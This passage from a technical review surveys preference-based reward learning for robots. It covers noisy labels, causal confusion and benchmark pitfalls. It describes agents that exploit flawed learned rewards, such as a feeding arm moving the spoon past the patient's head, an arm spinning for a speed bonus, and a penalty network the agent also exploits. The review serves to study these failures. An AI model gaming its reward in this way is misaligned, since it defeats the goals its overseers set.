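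Methods built on the shared code also inherit its defaults. After the exploration phase, PEBBLE keeps the policy but resets the network that estimates the value of actions. Cheng and colleagues found that performance then drops sharply, because the new value network learns from a reward model trained on few labels, some of them wrong. They report that earlier work, including PEBBLE, SURF, RUNE and MRN, had neglected this problem, and a comparison among methods that share the problem cannot reveal it.

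Another problem is that the same reward function produces the labels and scores the result. When Lee and colleagues trained the Walker robot on the benchmark's reward, it achieved the maximum score while walking on one leg. When they instead judged 200 pairs of clips themselves, the robot learned to walk on both legs. A scripted teacher would have labelled the one-legged walk as excellent, and a method that learned it would have received the maximum score.

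### Filtering out wrong labels

RIME is Cheng and colleagues' own extension of PEBBLE, and it tries to detect wrong labels. It relies on the fact that a neural network tends to learn the general pattern in its data before it memorises the exceptions. Suppose the loss on every correct label is at most $\rho$. The model then gives the truly better segment a probability of at least $e^{-\rho}$, so the loss on a flipped label is at least

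$$-\ln\big(1-e^{-\rho}\big)\approx-\ln\rho+\frac{\rho}{2}.$$

For $\rho=0.2$, this minimum is 1.71. RIME keeps labels whose loss is below a threshold of this kind, with an extra margin that shrinks during training. It reverses labels whose loss exceeds 6.9, meaning the model gave the chosen segment a probability below 0.001, and does not use the labels in between.

The filter needs a reward model that is roughly right from the start, since a confidently wrong one would lead it to discard correct labels. RIME therefore trains the reward model to predict the novelty reward during the exploration phase, and keeps the policy, the value network and the reward model when the labels arrive. On Walker, with 1,000 labels and a 30% error rate, PEBBLE scored 431. Adding only this pretraining and carry-over raised the score to 483, adding only the filter raised it to 457, and adding both raised it to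 741.

Cheng and colleagues also asked five students with no background in robotics to teach the Hopper robot a backflip, using 100 comparisons for each method. The students did not know which method had produced each pair they compared. RIME learned consecutive backflips and clearly outperformed PEBBLE, although nearly 40% of the students' answers contradicted a hand-written reward for the backflip. That reward came from Christiano and colleagues, who had found the flip it produced less elegant than the one learned from comparisons. Some of the answers counted as errors may therefore have been reasonable disagreements.

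In simulation, RIME failed on the Cheetah robot when the teacher flipped 40% of the labels at random. It succeeded with the students, though on different tasks. One reason may be that people err mostly when the two options are nearly equal, where a wrong answer does less damage. Cheng and colleagues say that the gap between B-Pref's errors and real human errors needs more study.

### Errors that depend on the pair

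Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested RIME with teachers whose chance of error depends on what the two segments contain. They believe they are the first to introduce such errors in this field, although B-Pref's random teacher already errs most on pairs with similar returns. Their teachers err on pairs with similar states, pairs that differ in the size of the robot's torques, or pairs with nearly equal returns under the current reward model. Some teachers combine two of these criteria.

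The type of error mattered as much as the rate. With 40% wrong labels on Walker, RIME scored 120 when the errors were spread evenly and 360 when they fell on segments with similar states. At the same error rate on Cheetah, it scored 309 with evenly spread errors but only 2 when they fell on pairs that the reward model could not separate. RIME's filter has little basis for detecting errors on those pairs. When the model gives both segments a probability of 0.5, right and wrong labels have the same loss, 0.69. But a teacher that errs on those pairs is artificial, because a person does not know which pairs the reward model cannot separate. Its errors also differ between methods, since they depend on each method's own reward model.

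Li and colleagues tested vision-language models as teachers, and the models' naturally occurring errors also suggest that mistakes on close calls do less harm than random ones. In a pole-balancing task, the smallest model gave the wrong answer 46% of the time, mostly on pairs of similar images. The agent still reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of errors was spread at random. On a harder task, in which a robot arm moves a ball into a goal, none of the models produced a successful policy.

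Li and colleagues also compared RIME with PEBBLE, SURF and RUNE, which have no filter, and concluded that such methods can beat RIME in most settings. They report that RIME was not the best of the four in 94% of cases on Cheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped, but the average returns in their tables give 81%, 50% and 28%. RIME is also more likely to lose to at least one of three methods than to any particular one. It had a higher average return than PEBBLE in 62 of the 96 combinations of robot, error type and error rate. Li and colleagues left out TREND, another method designed for noisy labels, because it had no open code.

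Their results also show how much scores can vary when two groups use the same code. Li and colleagues followed RIME's set-up, so some of their experiments with evenly spread errors repeat those of Cheng and colleagues, with the same number of labels (1,000 on Walker and 4,000 on Quadruped) and five runs each:

| Robot and error rate | RIME, 2024 runs | PEBBLE, 2024 runs | RIME, 2026 runs | PEBBLE, 2026 runs |
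|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Walker, 20% | 894 | 656 | 633 | 563 |
| Walker, 30% | 741 | 431 | 363 | 535 |
| Quadruped, 20% | 477 | 212 | 328 | 175 |
| Quadruped, 30% | 301 | 165 | 313 | 130 |

On Walker with 30% errors, RIME's score fell by half and the ranking of the two methods reversed. The reversal could be chance, because both scores in 2026 varied widely between runs, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large fall in RIME's own score. Training length or software versions may have differed. Rerunning a baseline is therefore safer than copying its published score, even when the code is public.

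### PEBBLE and the methods of 2026

*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) still uses B-Pref's teachers. It simulates several users with different preferences and, for each label, picks one of the five kinds of imperfect teacher at random.

*UBP2* (2026) departs further from PEBBLE by learning to predict how the environment responds to actions. While the label budget lasts, its agent simulates possible futures and chooses actions that it predicts will bring either high reward or new information. On the Meta-World arm tasks, it learned from fewer environment steps, on average, than model-free preference methods, which do not make such predictions. These methods included RUNE, which is built on PEBBLE. This suggests an advantage over PEBBLE too, but RUNE's results are an imperfect guide to PEBBLE's, since RUNE did worse than PEBBLE in Cheng and colleagues' tests with wrong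 labels. UBP2's experiments used an error-free teacher, so they do not show whether its advantage would hold under the mistakes that hurt PEBBLE most.

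## Rewards that predict preferences but train bad policies

A learned reward can fail even when its training labels are correct. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on error-free labels. The models predicted 93% to 98% of new comparisons correctly, yet agents trained on them did far worse than agents trained on the ground-truth reward. The paper's proposed explanation is *causal confusion*, in which the reward model relies on features that accompany good behaviour instead of the features that make it good.

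In one task, a robot arm feeds a patient with a spoon. The spoon approached from the front in nearly all the recorded attempts, so moving it further in that direction almost always brought it closer to the mouth. The reward model learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth. The agent trained on this reward moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

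### An example with 20 attempts

Suppose the spoon moves along a line, with the mouth at 0, negative positions in front of the face and positive positions behind it. An attempt that ends at $x$ earns a ground-truth reward of $-|x|$. Nineteen recorded attempts end at −19, −18 and so on up to −1, and one overshoots to 3.5. The reward model has learned $\hat r=x$.

The 20 attempts form 190 pairs. In the 171 pairs without the overshoot, the learned reward is always higher for the better attempt, because $x$ and $-|x|$ are equal in front of the face. The learned reward also correctly ranks the overshoot above the 16 attempts that end at −4 or further away. Its only errors are the three pairs in which it ranks the overshoot above the attempts that end at −3, −2 and −1, so its accuracy is 187/190, or 98.4%. But if the arm can reach position 20, an agent trained on the learned reward will go there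 and earn a true reward of −20, which is lower than that of the worst recorded attempt.

Testing the model on new attempts would not reveal the mistake if those attempts also ended mostly in front of the face.

### Accurate models and failed agents

For each task, Tien and colleagues trained an expert policy on the ground-truth reward and then replaced some of its actions with random ones, much as D-REX does with a cloned policy. They recorded 40, 120 or 324 trajectories at six noise levels and labelled every possible pair by its true returns, which gave 780, 7,140 or 52,326 comparisons. Another 60 trajectories gave 1,770 pairs for testing. They then fitted the reward model, froze it and trained a new agent on it for a million steps, using SAC in Reacher and PPO in the two assistive tasks, Feeding and Itch Scratching.

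The table gives results for the largest dataset, averaged over three seeds. In each pair of numbers, the first is for the agent trained on the learned reward and the second is for a reference agent trained on the ground-truth reward.

| Task | Held-out accuracy | Learned return | True return | Success rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
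| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |
| Lunar Lander | 94.3% | −1.4 / −6.3 | −747.1 / 178.6 | – |

In all four tasks, the reference agent's behaviour scored lower on the learned reward than the agents' own behaviour did, so the fault lay in the reward. If the agents had merely failed to maximise that reward, the reference agent's behaviour would have scored higher.

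Half-Cheetah was the exception, but only with more data. With 780 comparisons it showed the same failure. With 52,326, the learned reward gave the reference agent a return of 816 and the new agent only 191, so the reward was roughly right and the new agent had failed to maximise it. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the task being simple, since its true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the model receives as an input. That may also be why T-REX did well on this robot.

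In Reacher, an arm with two joints has to move its tip to a target. In the recorded trajectories, the arm tended to move slightly faster in states with high reward, so the reward model learned a small bonus for speed. Suppose the bonus is 0.1 per unit of speed. At recorded speeds of up to 5, it adds at most 0.5 per step and changes few rankings, but at a speed of 50 it adds 5. The agent in the experiment folded its arm and spun as fast as it could. The model had correctly ranked a folded arm below one that reached the target, but its training data included no folded arm spinning that fast.

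More data helped only in some tasks. The success rate in Feeding rose from 6% with 780 comparisons to 44% with 7,140 and 60% with 52,326. In Reacher, the largest dataset gave the highest accuracy but the worst true return, −42.7, compared with −13.3 for the smallest dataset and −11.9 for the middle one.

### Irrelevant features, wrong labels and larger networks

The true reward in Reacher depends only on the distance to the target and the force used. When Tien and colleagues removed the other inputs, such as joint angles and speeds, the agent did much better, and each irrelevant input they left in made it worse. Removing inputs did not help in Feeding, because the misleading feature there was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the reward model needs.

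Hiding relevant features from the reward model greatly harmed the trained policy. In one Feeding experiment, the agent succeeded 97% of the time when the reward model could observe the food and 4% when it could not. In the second case, the agent brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so the information was necessary for learning the reward but not for doing the task.

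Reward learning failed on the Itch Scratching task even when the network received all the relevant measurements and no irrelevant ones. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right spot, has moved since the last contact and does not press too hard. The network did not learn this combination of conditions, but performance improved drastically when it also received a signal that a scratch had occurred.

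Tien and colleagues studied wrong labels using the kinds of imperfect teachers in B-Pref. The teacher that draws its answers from the Bradley-Terry formula mislabelled fewer than 3% of the pairs. The resulting reward model was at least as accurate on the test pairs as one trained on error-free labels, but the agent trained with it did far worse. The same happened with the teacher that skips pairs of poor trajectories, although skipping had not hurt PEBBLE. This may be because PEBBLE keeps collecting labels on its agent's latest behaviour, whereas these reward models were trained on a fixed dataset with few comparisons between bad outcomes.

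Performance improved steadily with reward network size only in Feeding with the largest dataset. In Reacher, performance first rose as the network grew, then fell below that of the smallest network.

Tien and colleagues also tried two remedies. The first was to subtract a penalty from the reward when a separate network, trained in advance, judged that the agent's behaviour differed from the training data. This made matters worse, because the agent found ways to exploit that network too. The second was a preliminary test of online learning, in which they alternated 50 times between labelling ten new trajectories and updating the reward model and the policy. Performance remained poor even though test error stayed low. New labels had corrected such exploits in the 2018 Atari experiments, so collecting labels during training can help, but it does not guarantee a sound reward.

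### Retraining an agent from scratch

In the online form, an agent's good performance does not prove that its reward model is sound, because the model changes as the agent learns and each version only has to be accurate about the agent's behaviour at the time. A stricter test is to freeze the final reward model and train a new agent on it, as Ibarz and colleagues did in a small part of their Atari study. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) focuses on this retraining test.

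The experiment used the imitation library's version of the 2017 method on Half-Cheetah, with 2,000 synthetic comparisons in every run. The settings differed in how long the original agent trained while the labels came in, from one million to eight million steps in total. Each setting had ten reward-learning runs, and five new agents trained on each finished reward. Training the original agents for longer improved their performance but made the new agents perform worse.

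The labelled segments suggest why. With one million steps, they ranged from bad to good running, but with eight million, the original agent soon ran well, so nearly all of them showed good running. The reward model then had little information about the clumsy movements every new agent starts with. This may explain why the learned reward failed on Half-Cheetah here but was roughly correct in Tien and colleagues' experiments, where the data ranged from random to expert behaviour.

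McKinney and colleagues also tested a grid world with two rooms joined by a narrow gap, in which the agent earns reward for staying in the inner room. The original agents rarely left that room, so the learned reward outside it was mostly guesswork. With a single reward network, some new agents did much better than the original ones, but almost as many earned close to nothing because the network wrongly predicted a high reward outside and they went after it. When the rewards from five networks were averaged, every new agent did at least as well as its predecessor. Averaging reduces such errors because the networks seldom make the same one. The ensemble hardly affected the original agents, so an experiment that scored only those agents would have found no benefit. However, the task was small and artificial, and an ensemble might not fix the failures that Tien and colleagues found, which came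 from features that mislead consistently.

A learned reward can also train new agents well. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) used a task in which a point moves around a wall to a goal. New agents trained on a reward learned from comparisons reached a true return of −5.6, against −5.2 for agents trained on the true reward. Rewards from two versions of AIRL, which learns from demonstrations, failed to train new agents well. The agents trained alongside those rewards scored −5.4 and −5.1, but new agents scored −27.3 and −30.7.

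Retraining takes a lot of computation, and a bad result can come from the learning algorithm, as it did in Half-Cheetah. A good result applies only to the environment in which the agent trained. Gleave and colleagues describe a user who prefers outcome A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A, so the reward looks correct. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the worst outcome.

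### The EPIC distance

Gleave and colleagues proposed a way to compare two reward functions without training an agent, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) distance. It ignores differences that cannot affect the best policy. Besides a change of scale, these include *potential shaping*, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state. Over a long trajectory, the additions cancel except for a term that depends on the starting state. EPIC removes them by replacing each reward function $R$ with

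$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb E\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where $S$, $S'$ and $A$ are states and an action drawn independently at random. It then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen collection of transitions, called the *coverage distribution*, and converts it into a distance:

$$D=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

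In the spoon example, the reward depends only on the position reached, so the adjustment subtracts a constant. The distance depends on which positions the comparison includes. Over the 20 recorded end positions, the correlation is 0.97 and the distance is 0.12. Over positions behind the head, the distance is 1 because the learned reward rises exactly as the true reward falls.

Tien and colleagues found the same dependence in practice. A larger reward network was closer to the true reward than a smaller one on the states in the training data (a distance of 0.210 versus 0.233), but further from it on the states that agents visited while learning from these rewards (0.707 versus 0.598). A distance of 0.707 means that the learned reward was uncorrelated with the true one. Wrong labels had a similar effect in Feeding, where they reduced the distance from 0.165 to 0.136 on the training data but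 raised it from 0.130 to 0.164 on the states visited later.

Gleave and colleagues prove that an agent that perfectly optimizes the learned reward loses at most an amount proportional to $K\cdot D$, where $D$ is the distance between the learned and true rewards. To find $K$, compare how often the best policy for each reward visits each transition with how often that transition appears in the coverage distribution, and take the largest ratio. If the coverage distribution omits a transition that the best policy for the learned reward visits, no finite $K$ exists and the guarantee fails.

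Mirage, a reward designed to demonstrate this, matches the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where it is higher than at the goal. Over transitions from a random policy, its distance from the true reward was 0.017, compared with 0.069 for the reward learned from comparisons. But agents trained on Mirage did worse, scoring −30.4 against −5.6 for agents trained on the learned reward. Mirage's distance rose to 0.397 when it was measured on a mixture of random and expert behaviour, which reached the remote spot often enough to expose the problem.

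A large EPIC distance from the true reward does not prove that a learned reward will train a bad agent. In a simple grid world, McKinney and colleagues saw this distance grow after 400,000 training steps, while new agents trained on the learned reward performed as well as before. EPIC also requires the true reward, so it is mostly limited to benchmarks.

### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, offer a measure that needs only a person's preferences. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is

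$$\sigma_{\text{TAC}}=\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}},$$

where $P$ is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function put in the same order, $Q$ is the number they put in opposite orders, and $X_0$ and $Y_0$ count the pairs tied only by the reward function and only by the person. It ranges from −1 to 1.

Their example is a reward function for driving that gives 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A driver who crashes on 10% of trips and completes the rest safely averages 4, so the reward function ranks this driver above the parked car. Most people would presumably reverse that order but agree with the reward function on the other five of the six pairs that these four options form, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

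When there are no ties, the coefficient is twice the accuracy minus 1, so it shares the main weakness of held-out accuracy. The spoon reward gets 0.97, and the Reacher reward that taught an arm to spin would get 0.93. Muslimani and colleagues warn that the coefficient may miss errors in other parts of the task unless the trajectories are diverse.

The coefficient is still useful for choosing between hand-written rewards. Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of reward functions for a small grid world. Without the coefficient, they picked the reward that trained the better agent 65% of the time, compared with 93% when they had it. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, another 11 practitioners set the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander. Agents trained on these rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time if the designers had seen the coefficient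 and 20% if they had not, although the standard errors were large (18 and 20 percentage points).

The same paper turns the coefficient into a training loss called Soft-TAC, which replaces the count of correct pairs with a smooth function of the difference in returns. Like the 2017 allowance for random answers, it gives little weight to labels that strongly contradict the model. With preferences derived from people's ratings, Soft-TAC rewards produced an average return of −23.3 in Reacher, compared with −30.6 for the usual loss and −3.5 for the true reward. In Hopper, the average return was 1,011 with Soft-TAC, 991 with the usual loss and 2,540 with the true reward. Training for agreement with people therefore left most of the gap between the usual loss and the true reward in both tasks.

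In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) tested whether the coefficient predicts which of two trained agents a judge will prefer. A language model wrote reward functions for a racing game, and a model that accepts video compared the agents trained on them. The coefficient predicted these comparisons clearly better than chance only when it was based on about 100 earlier preferences. Their system had used at most 40 preferences to compute the coefficient when discarding unpromising rewards, so they concluded that this step had probably contributed little.

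### Asking for reasons as well as choices

If two features always occur together in the data, no number of choices can show which one the judge cares about. A reason can. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, describe ReCouPLe, a method that learns from a choice and a short written explanation. A language model turns the explanation into a vector $\psi$, and ReCouPLe splits its numerical description $\phi(\tau)$ of each segment into a part along $\psi$ and a remainder:

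$$\phi_{\parallel}(\tau)=\frac{\phi(\tau)^{\top}\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi,\qquad \phi_{\perp}(\tau)=\phi(\tau)-\phi_{\parallel}(\tau).$$

The predicted return splits in the same way. Training requires the part along $\psi$ to explain the choice between the two segments, and the stricter of two versions also penalises any difference between the segments in the rest of the return.

In the main test, a simulated robot arm had to handle the larger of two cubes. In the pick-up task, the larger cube was always red during training and always blue in the test. A Bradley-Terry model trained on that task correctly predicted 54% of the test preferences from measurements of the scene but only 17% from images, so with images its predictions usually followed the colour. Training on a second task with the opposite colours raised accuracy to 60% with measurements but left it at 17% with images. Given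 the reason "the cube is larger", the stricter version of ReCouPLe reached 82% with measurements and 71% with images. When only a quarter of the comparisons came with reasons, its accuracy with measurements was still 78%.

The looser version requires only that the part along $\psi$ matter more than the remainder. Using measurements, it reached 63% with two tasks and 60% with four, compared with 71% for the model without reasons on four tasks. Hwang and colleagues also trained agents offline on the learned rewards. An agent can succeed on some offline datasets even with a wrong reward, but here both versions of ReCouPLe did better than copying the recorded behaviour. However, a program wrote all the reasons and identified exactly the right feature, whereas people may give vague or mistaken reasons.

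In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) collected 350 comparisons of a simulated vehicle driving off-road, in which people explained each choice with labels such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". The reward model learns to predict both the choices and the reasons. A separate *regularisation* term penalises large rewards and abrupt changes from one step to the next. The agent trains on the task's own reward plus the learned reward multiplied by 0.1 or 0.2. In the table, the blind rating is how often three annotators chose an agent's trajectory without knowing which agent had produced it.

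| Reward model trained on | Success, weight 0.1 | Success, weight 0.2 | Blind rating, weight 0.1 | Blind rating, weight 0.2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Choices only | 66.7% | 65.0% | 33.1% | 23.1% |
| Choices and reasons | 73.3% | 68.3% | 65.4% | 66.6% |
| Choices and regularisation | 75.0% | 81.7% | 68.3% | 81.8% |
| Choices, reasons and regularisation | 78.3% | 73.3% | 67.2% | 80.0% |

Adding reasons to choices improved the results at both weights. However, regularisation without reasons did at least as well as reasons without regularisation on every measure in the table, and it requires no extra input from annotators. Adding reasons to regularisation raised the success rate at the lower weight but reduced it at the higher one. The experiment had no misleading feature like the colour of the cubes, so it did not test whether people's reasons can prevent causal confusion.

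## Offline test data on which a wrong reward also succeeds

The agents in the previous section failed because they went outside the labelled data. An offline agent is less likely to do this because most offline algorithms are pessimistic, meaning they avoid actions that are rare in the data. In the spoon example, an agent that keeps to the recorded end positions stops at 3.5 instead of continuing to 20. This caution protects the agent, but it also means the agent can score well with a wrong reward, so its score is a poor test of the reward.

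### The offline procedure and D4RL

Daniel Shin, Anca Dragan and Daniel Brown describe the offline procedure in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*. The judge compares segments cut from existing recordings, a reward model fitted to those comparisons assigns a reward to every recorded step, and an offline algorithm trains a policy on the recordings with these rewards. The robot doesn't have to move during this process, which is useful when trial and error would be dangerous and no good simulator exists.

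Testing the procedure requires recorded behaviour with a known reward, which D4RL, a public collection released by Justin Fu and colleagues in 2020, provides. Its best-known data come from three simulated robots, Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah. For each robot, the "random" set comes from an untrained policy, "medium" from a partly trained one and "expert" from a fully trained one. "Medium-replay" contains the data an agent stored during training, and "medium-expert" combines medium and expert data. Scores are usually scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100.

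Shin and colleagues checked whether these data were suitable before using them. They trained agents on 17 D4RL sets with the true reward, with zero reward, and with a constant reward equal to the average. On 12 of the 17 sets, agents trained with uninformative rewards lost less than 20% of the achievable improvement. On Hopper's medium data, for example, agents scored 1,193 with the constant reward and 1,152 with the true reward. The reward mattered much more in the mazes, where the data show a ball rolling to random places. In the medium-sized maze, agents scored 135 with the true reward, 35 with zero reward, and 31 with the constant reward.

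Part of this result comes from the learning algorithm, advantage-weighted regression. It copies each recorded action with a weight of $\exp(A/\beta)$, where $A$ measures how much better the action turned out than expected and $\beta$ is a constant. If every reward is zero, $A$ is zero and every weight is 1, so the algorithm copies all the data equally. It also did badly on some datasets whatever the reward. On HalfCheetah, its return with the true reward was 4,096 on medium data but only 468 on expert data, so a wrong reward can match the true reward's score on expert data without producing an expert policy.

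Shin and colleagues also built tests in which copying the data could not succeed. In one, the data were 1,000 random attempts at a pole-balancing task, and the judge wanted the pole to spin anticlockwise. The pole did this for an average of 72 out of 200 steps in the random attempts, and for 190 with the trained agent.

### Why a negated reward can work

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that copying the data only partly explains why agents succeed with a wrong reward. They trained about 16,000 agents with five offline algorithms, giving each agent either the true reward or one of three wrong ones: zero everywhere, a random number between 0 and 1 at each step, or the true reward with its sign reversed. On several Hopper and Walker2d datasets, agents with wrong rewards did better than agents that copied the data, and in a few cases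 better than agents with the true reward.

Their explanation has two parts. The first is pessimism. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves

$$\max_\pi V^{\pi}_{\tilde r}\quad\text{subject to}\quad V^{\pi}_{c}\le 0,$$

where $V^\pi$ is the expected discounted total under policy $\pi$, $\tilde r$ is the reward in the data, right or wrong, and $c$ is 1 for any state and action that the data do not contain and 0 otherwise. The agent therefore looks for behaviour that it can continue without ever leaving the data. Li and colleagues call this the survival instinct. The second part is the data themselves. A Hopper episode ends when the robot falls, so long episodes show competent hopping, and only competent hopping lets the agent stay within the data for long.

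Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and the learner charges 2 for every step outside the data, so leaving for good costs 200. The data show three kinds of behaviour. Hopping forward earns a true reward of 1 per step and hopping on the spot earns 0.2, and both can go on indefinitely. Lunging also earns 1 per step, but the robot falls after ten steps and the recording stops. The learner then values the three as follows, taking the random reward at its average of 0.5:

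| Reward in the data | Hopping forward | Lunging | Hopping on the spot |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| True | 100 | −171 | 20 |
| Zero | 0 | −181 | 0 |
| Random | 50 | −176 | 50 |
| Negated | −100 | −190 | −20 |

Lunging ranks last under every reward, so if the data contained only lunging and hopping forward, all four rewards would produce the same good policy. When the data also include hopping on the spot, the zero and random rewards cannot distinguish it from hopping forward, and it scores higher than hopping forward under the negated reward.

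Wrong rewards worked best on data in which longer episodes had higher returns, such as Hopper's medium set. They generally did worse than the true reward on the medium-replay sets of Hopper and Walker2d, which contain many ways to stay upright. HalfCheetah episodes all last 1,000 steps, so length doesn't indicate quality, and wrong rewards there mostly did no better than copying the data's behavior. On expert data, copying is enough, and all five algorithms reached expert level with wrong rewards on Walker2d and HalfCheetah.

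ATAC and PSPI, the two algorithms with proven pessimism, were the most robust to wrong rewards. Implicit Q-learning (IQL), which most offline preference studies use, succeeded only sometimes. When they trained on wrong rewards, Li and colleagues also deleted the final step of each fall from the Hopper and Walker2d data. If a fall instead ends the episode with no further penalty, lunging in the example is worth −9.6 under the negated reward and becomes the best choice. The success of negated rewards may therefore depend on this deletion.

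Li and colleagues see the result as partly good news because it suggests that offline learning can work with a poor reward if the data are well chosen. But it is a serious problem for tests of reward learning, because a high score may come from the learned reward, from the data and the algorithm's caution, or from both.

### Preference Transformer and Inverse Preference Learning

*Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021), an earlier version of Shin's work, looked for D4RL tasks on which a zero or constant reward fails. Much of the evidence for two influential 2023 methods still came from the D4RL robots.

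Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, questioned the assumption that a judge adds up the rewards in a segment with equal weight. Their model uses a transformer, a neural network for sequences, and replaces the return in the Bradley-Terry formula with

$$\sum_t w_t\,\hat r_t.$$

The reward $\hat r_t$ depends on the segment up to step $t$, while the weight $w_t$ depends on the whole segment, so the model can give more weight to a decisive moment such as a fall. The policy then trains on $\hat r_t$ without the weights. The researchers labelled the segments themselves, making 500 comparisons for each medium-replay set and 100 for each medium-expert set.

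Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, reused these labels but removed the reward model. Many reinforcement learning algorithms learn a function $Q(s,a)$, the return to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Since $Q$ equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value $V$ of the next state, it implies a reward:

$$r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'}[V(s')].$$

Inverse Preference Learning (IPL) puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss and trains $Q$ directly on the comparisons. It also penalises large implied rewards, because comparisons leave a constant undetermined and $Q$ could otherwise grow without limit. IPL uses less than a tenth as many parameters as Preference Transformer.

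Both studies trained their policies with IQL and compared their method with an ordinary reward model, which scores each step separately. The table gives their normalised scores.

| Data set | True reward | Ordinary model, Kim and colleagues | Preference Transformer | Ordinary model, Hejna and Sadigh | IPL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hopper, medium-replay | 83.1 | 11.6 | 84.5 | 70.2 | 73.6 |
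| Hopper, medium-expert | 73.6 | 57.8 | 69.0 | 103.0 | 74.5 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 73.1 | 72.1 | 71.3 | 68.8 | 59.9 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 107.8 | 108.3 | 110.1 | 109.1 | 108.5 |
| Average | 84.4 | 62.4 | 83.7 | 87.8 | 79.1 |

The last Walker2d set cannot distinguish these methods, since all five scores are within 2.4 points of one another. Hopper's medium-replay set is more informative, because scores there ranged from 11.6 to 84.5, so the reward must have made a difference. But much of Preference Transformer's lead disappeared when Hejna and Sadigh tuned the ordinary model more carefully and also trained it on cropped segments. The ordinary model's average score was then higher than Preference Transformer's and even higher than the average with the true reward.

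Neither study's main comparison includes a wrong reward, so the table does not show how much the preferences contributed to each score. The evidence for Preference Transformer is stronger on AntMaze, a D4RL task in which a four-legged robot walks through a maze. The method averaged 49.4, compared with 20.2 for the ordinary model and 58.8 for the true reward. All three used the same behaviour data and algorithm, so the difference must come from the rewards.

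IPL's additional tests on the Meta-World arm tasks are harder to interpret. Its success rate at pressing a button rose from 53% with 500 comparisons to 90% with 4,000. The policy trained only on the segments in those comparisons, so the improvement could have come from having more behaviour to learn from rather than from the additional preferences.

### The wrong-reward control

The remedy is to train the same algorithm on the same data with the true reward and with wrong ones. If the scores are similar, the data cannot test reward learning. Li and colleagues turn this into a number:

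$$\text{bias}=\frac{J^*}{\max\{J^*-\min(J_{\text{zero}},J_{\text{random}},J_{\text{negated}}),\,0\}},$$

where $J^*$ is an estimate of the best possible return and the other terms are the true returns of agents trained on the three wrong rewards. If the best return is 100 and the worst of the three agents reaches 90, the bias is 10; if it reaches only 50, the bias is 2. With ATAC, the bias was infinite for the expert sets of Hopper and Walker2d.

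In *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) collected new data for their method, LiRE, and ran this control on all of it. For eight Meta-World tasks, they saved everything online agents did during training, stopping when about half of the agents' attempts succeeded, so the data contain many failures as well as successes. The table shows success rates in per cent, averaged over six seeds, with IQL as the learner in the control. The last two columns come from agents trained on 500 error-free comparisons.

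| Task | True | Zero | Random | Negated | Preference Transformer | IPL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Box-close | 93.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 5.9 |
| Sweep | 98.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 43.1 | 27.2 |
| Lever-pull | 98.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 82.4 | 31.2 |
| Button-press-topdown-wall | 56.3 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 8.9 |
| Button-press-topdown | 88.3 | 12.1 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 22.9 | 34.7 |
| Dial-turn | 75.4 | 16.1 | 13.9 | 2.4 | 68.7 | 31.5 |
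| Sweep-into | 78.8 | 24.7 | 23.4 | 0.1 | 20.5 | 32.2 |
| Drawer-open | 100.0 | 25.7 | 22.3 | 0.0 | 88.7 | 19.0 |

Training on the true reward gives far higher scores on every task, so success here requires a reasonably good reward. The control, an agent with zero reward, did better than Preference Transformer's 20.5% on sweep-into and IPL's 19% on drawer-open, so neither score is evidence of partial success.

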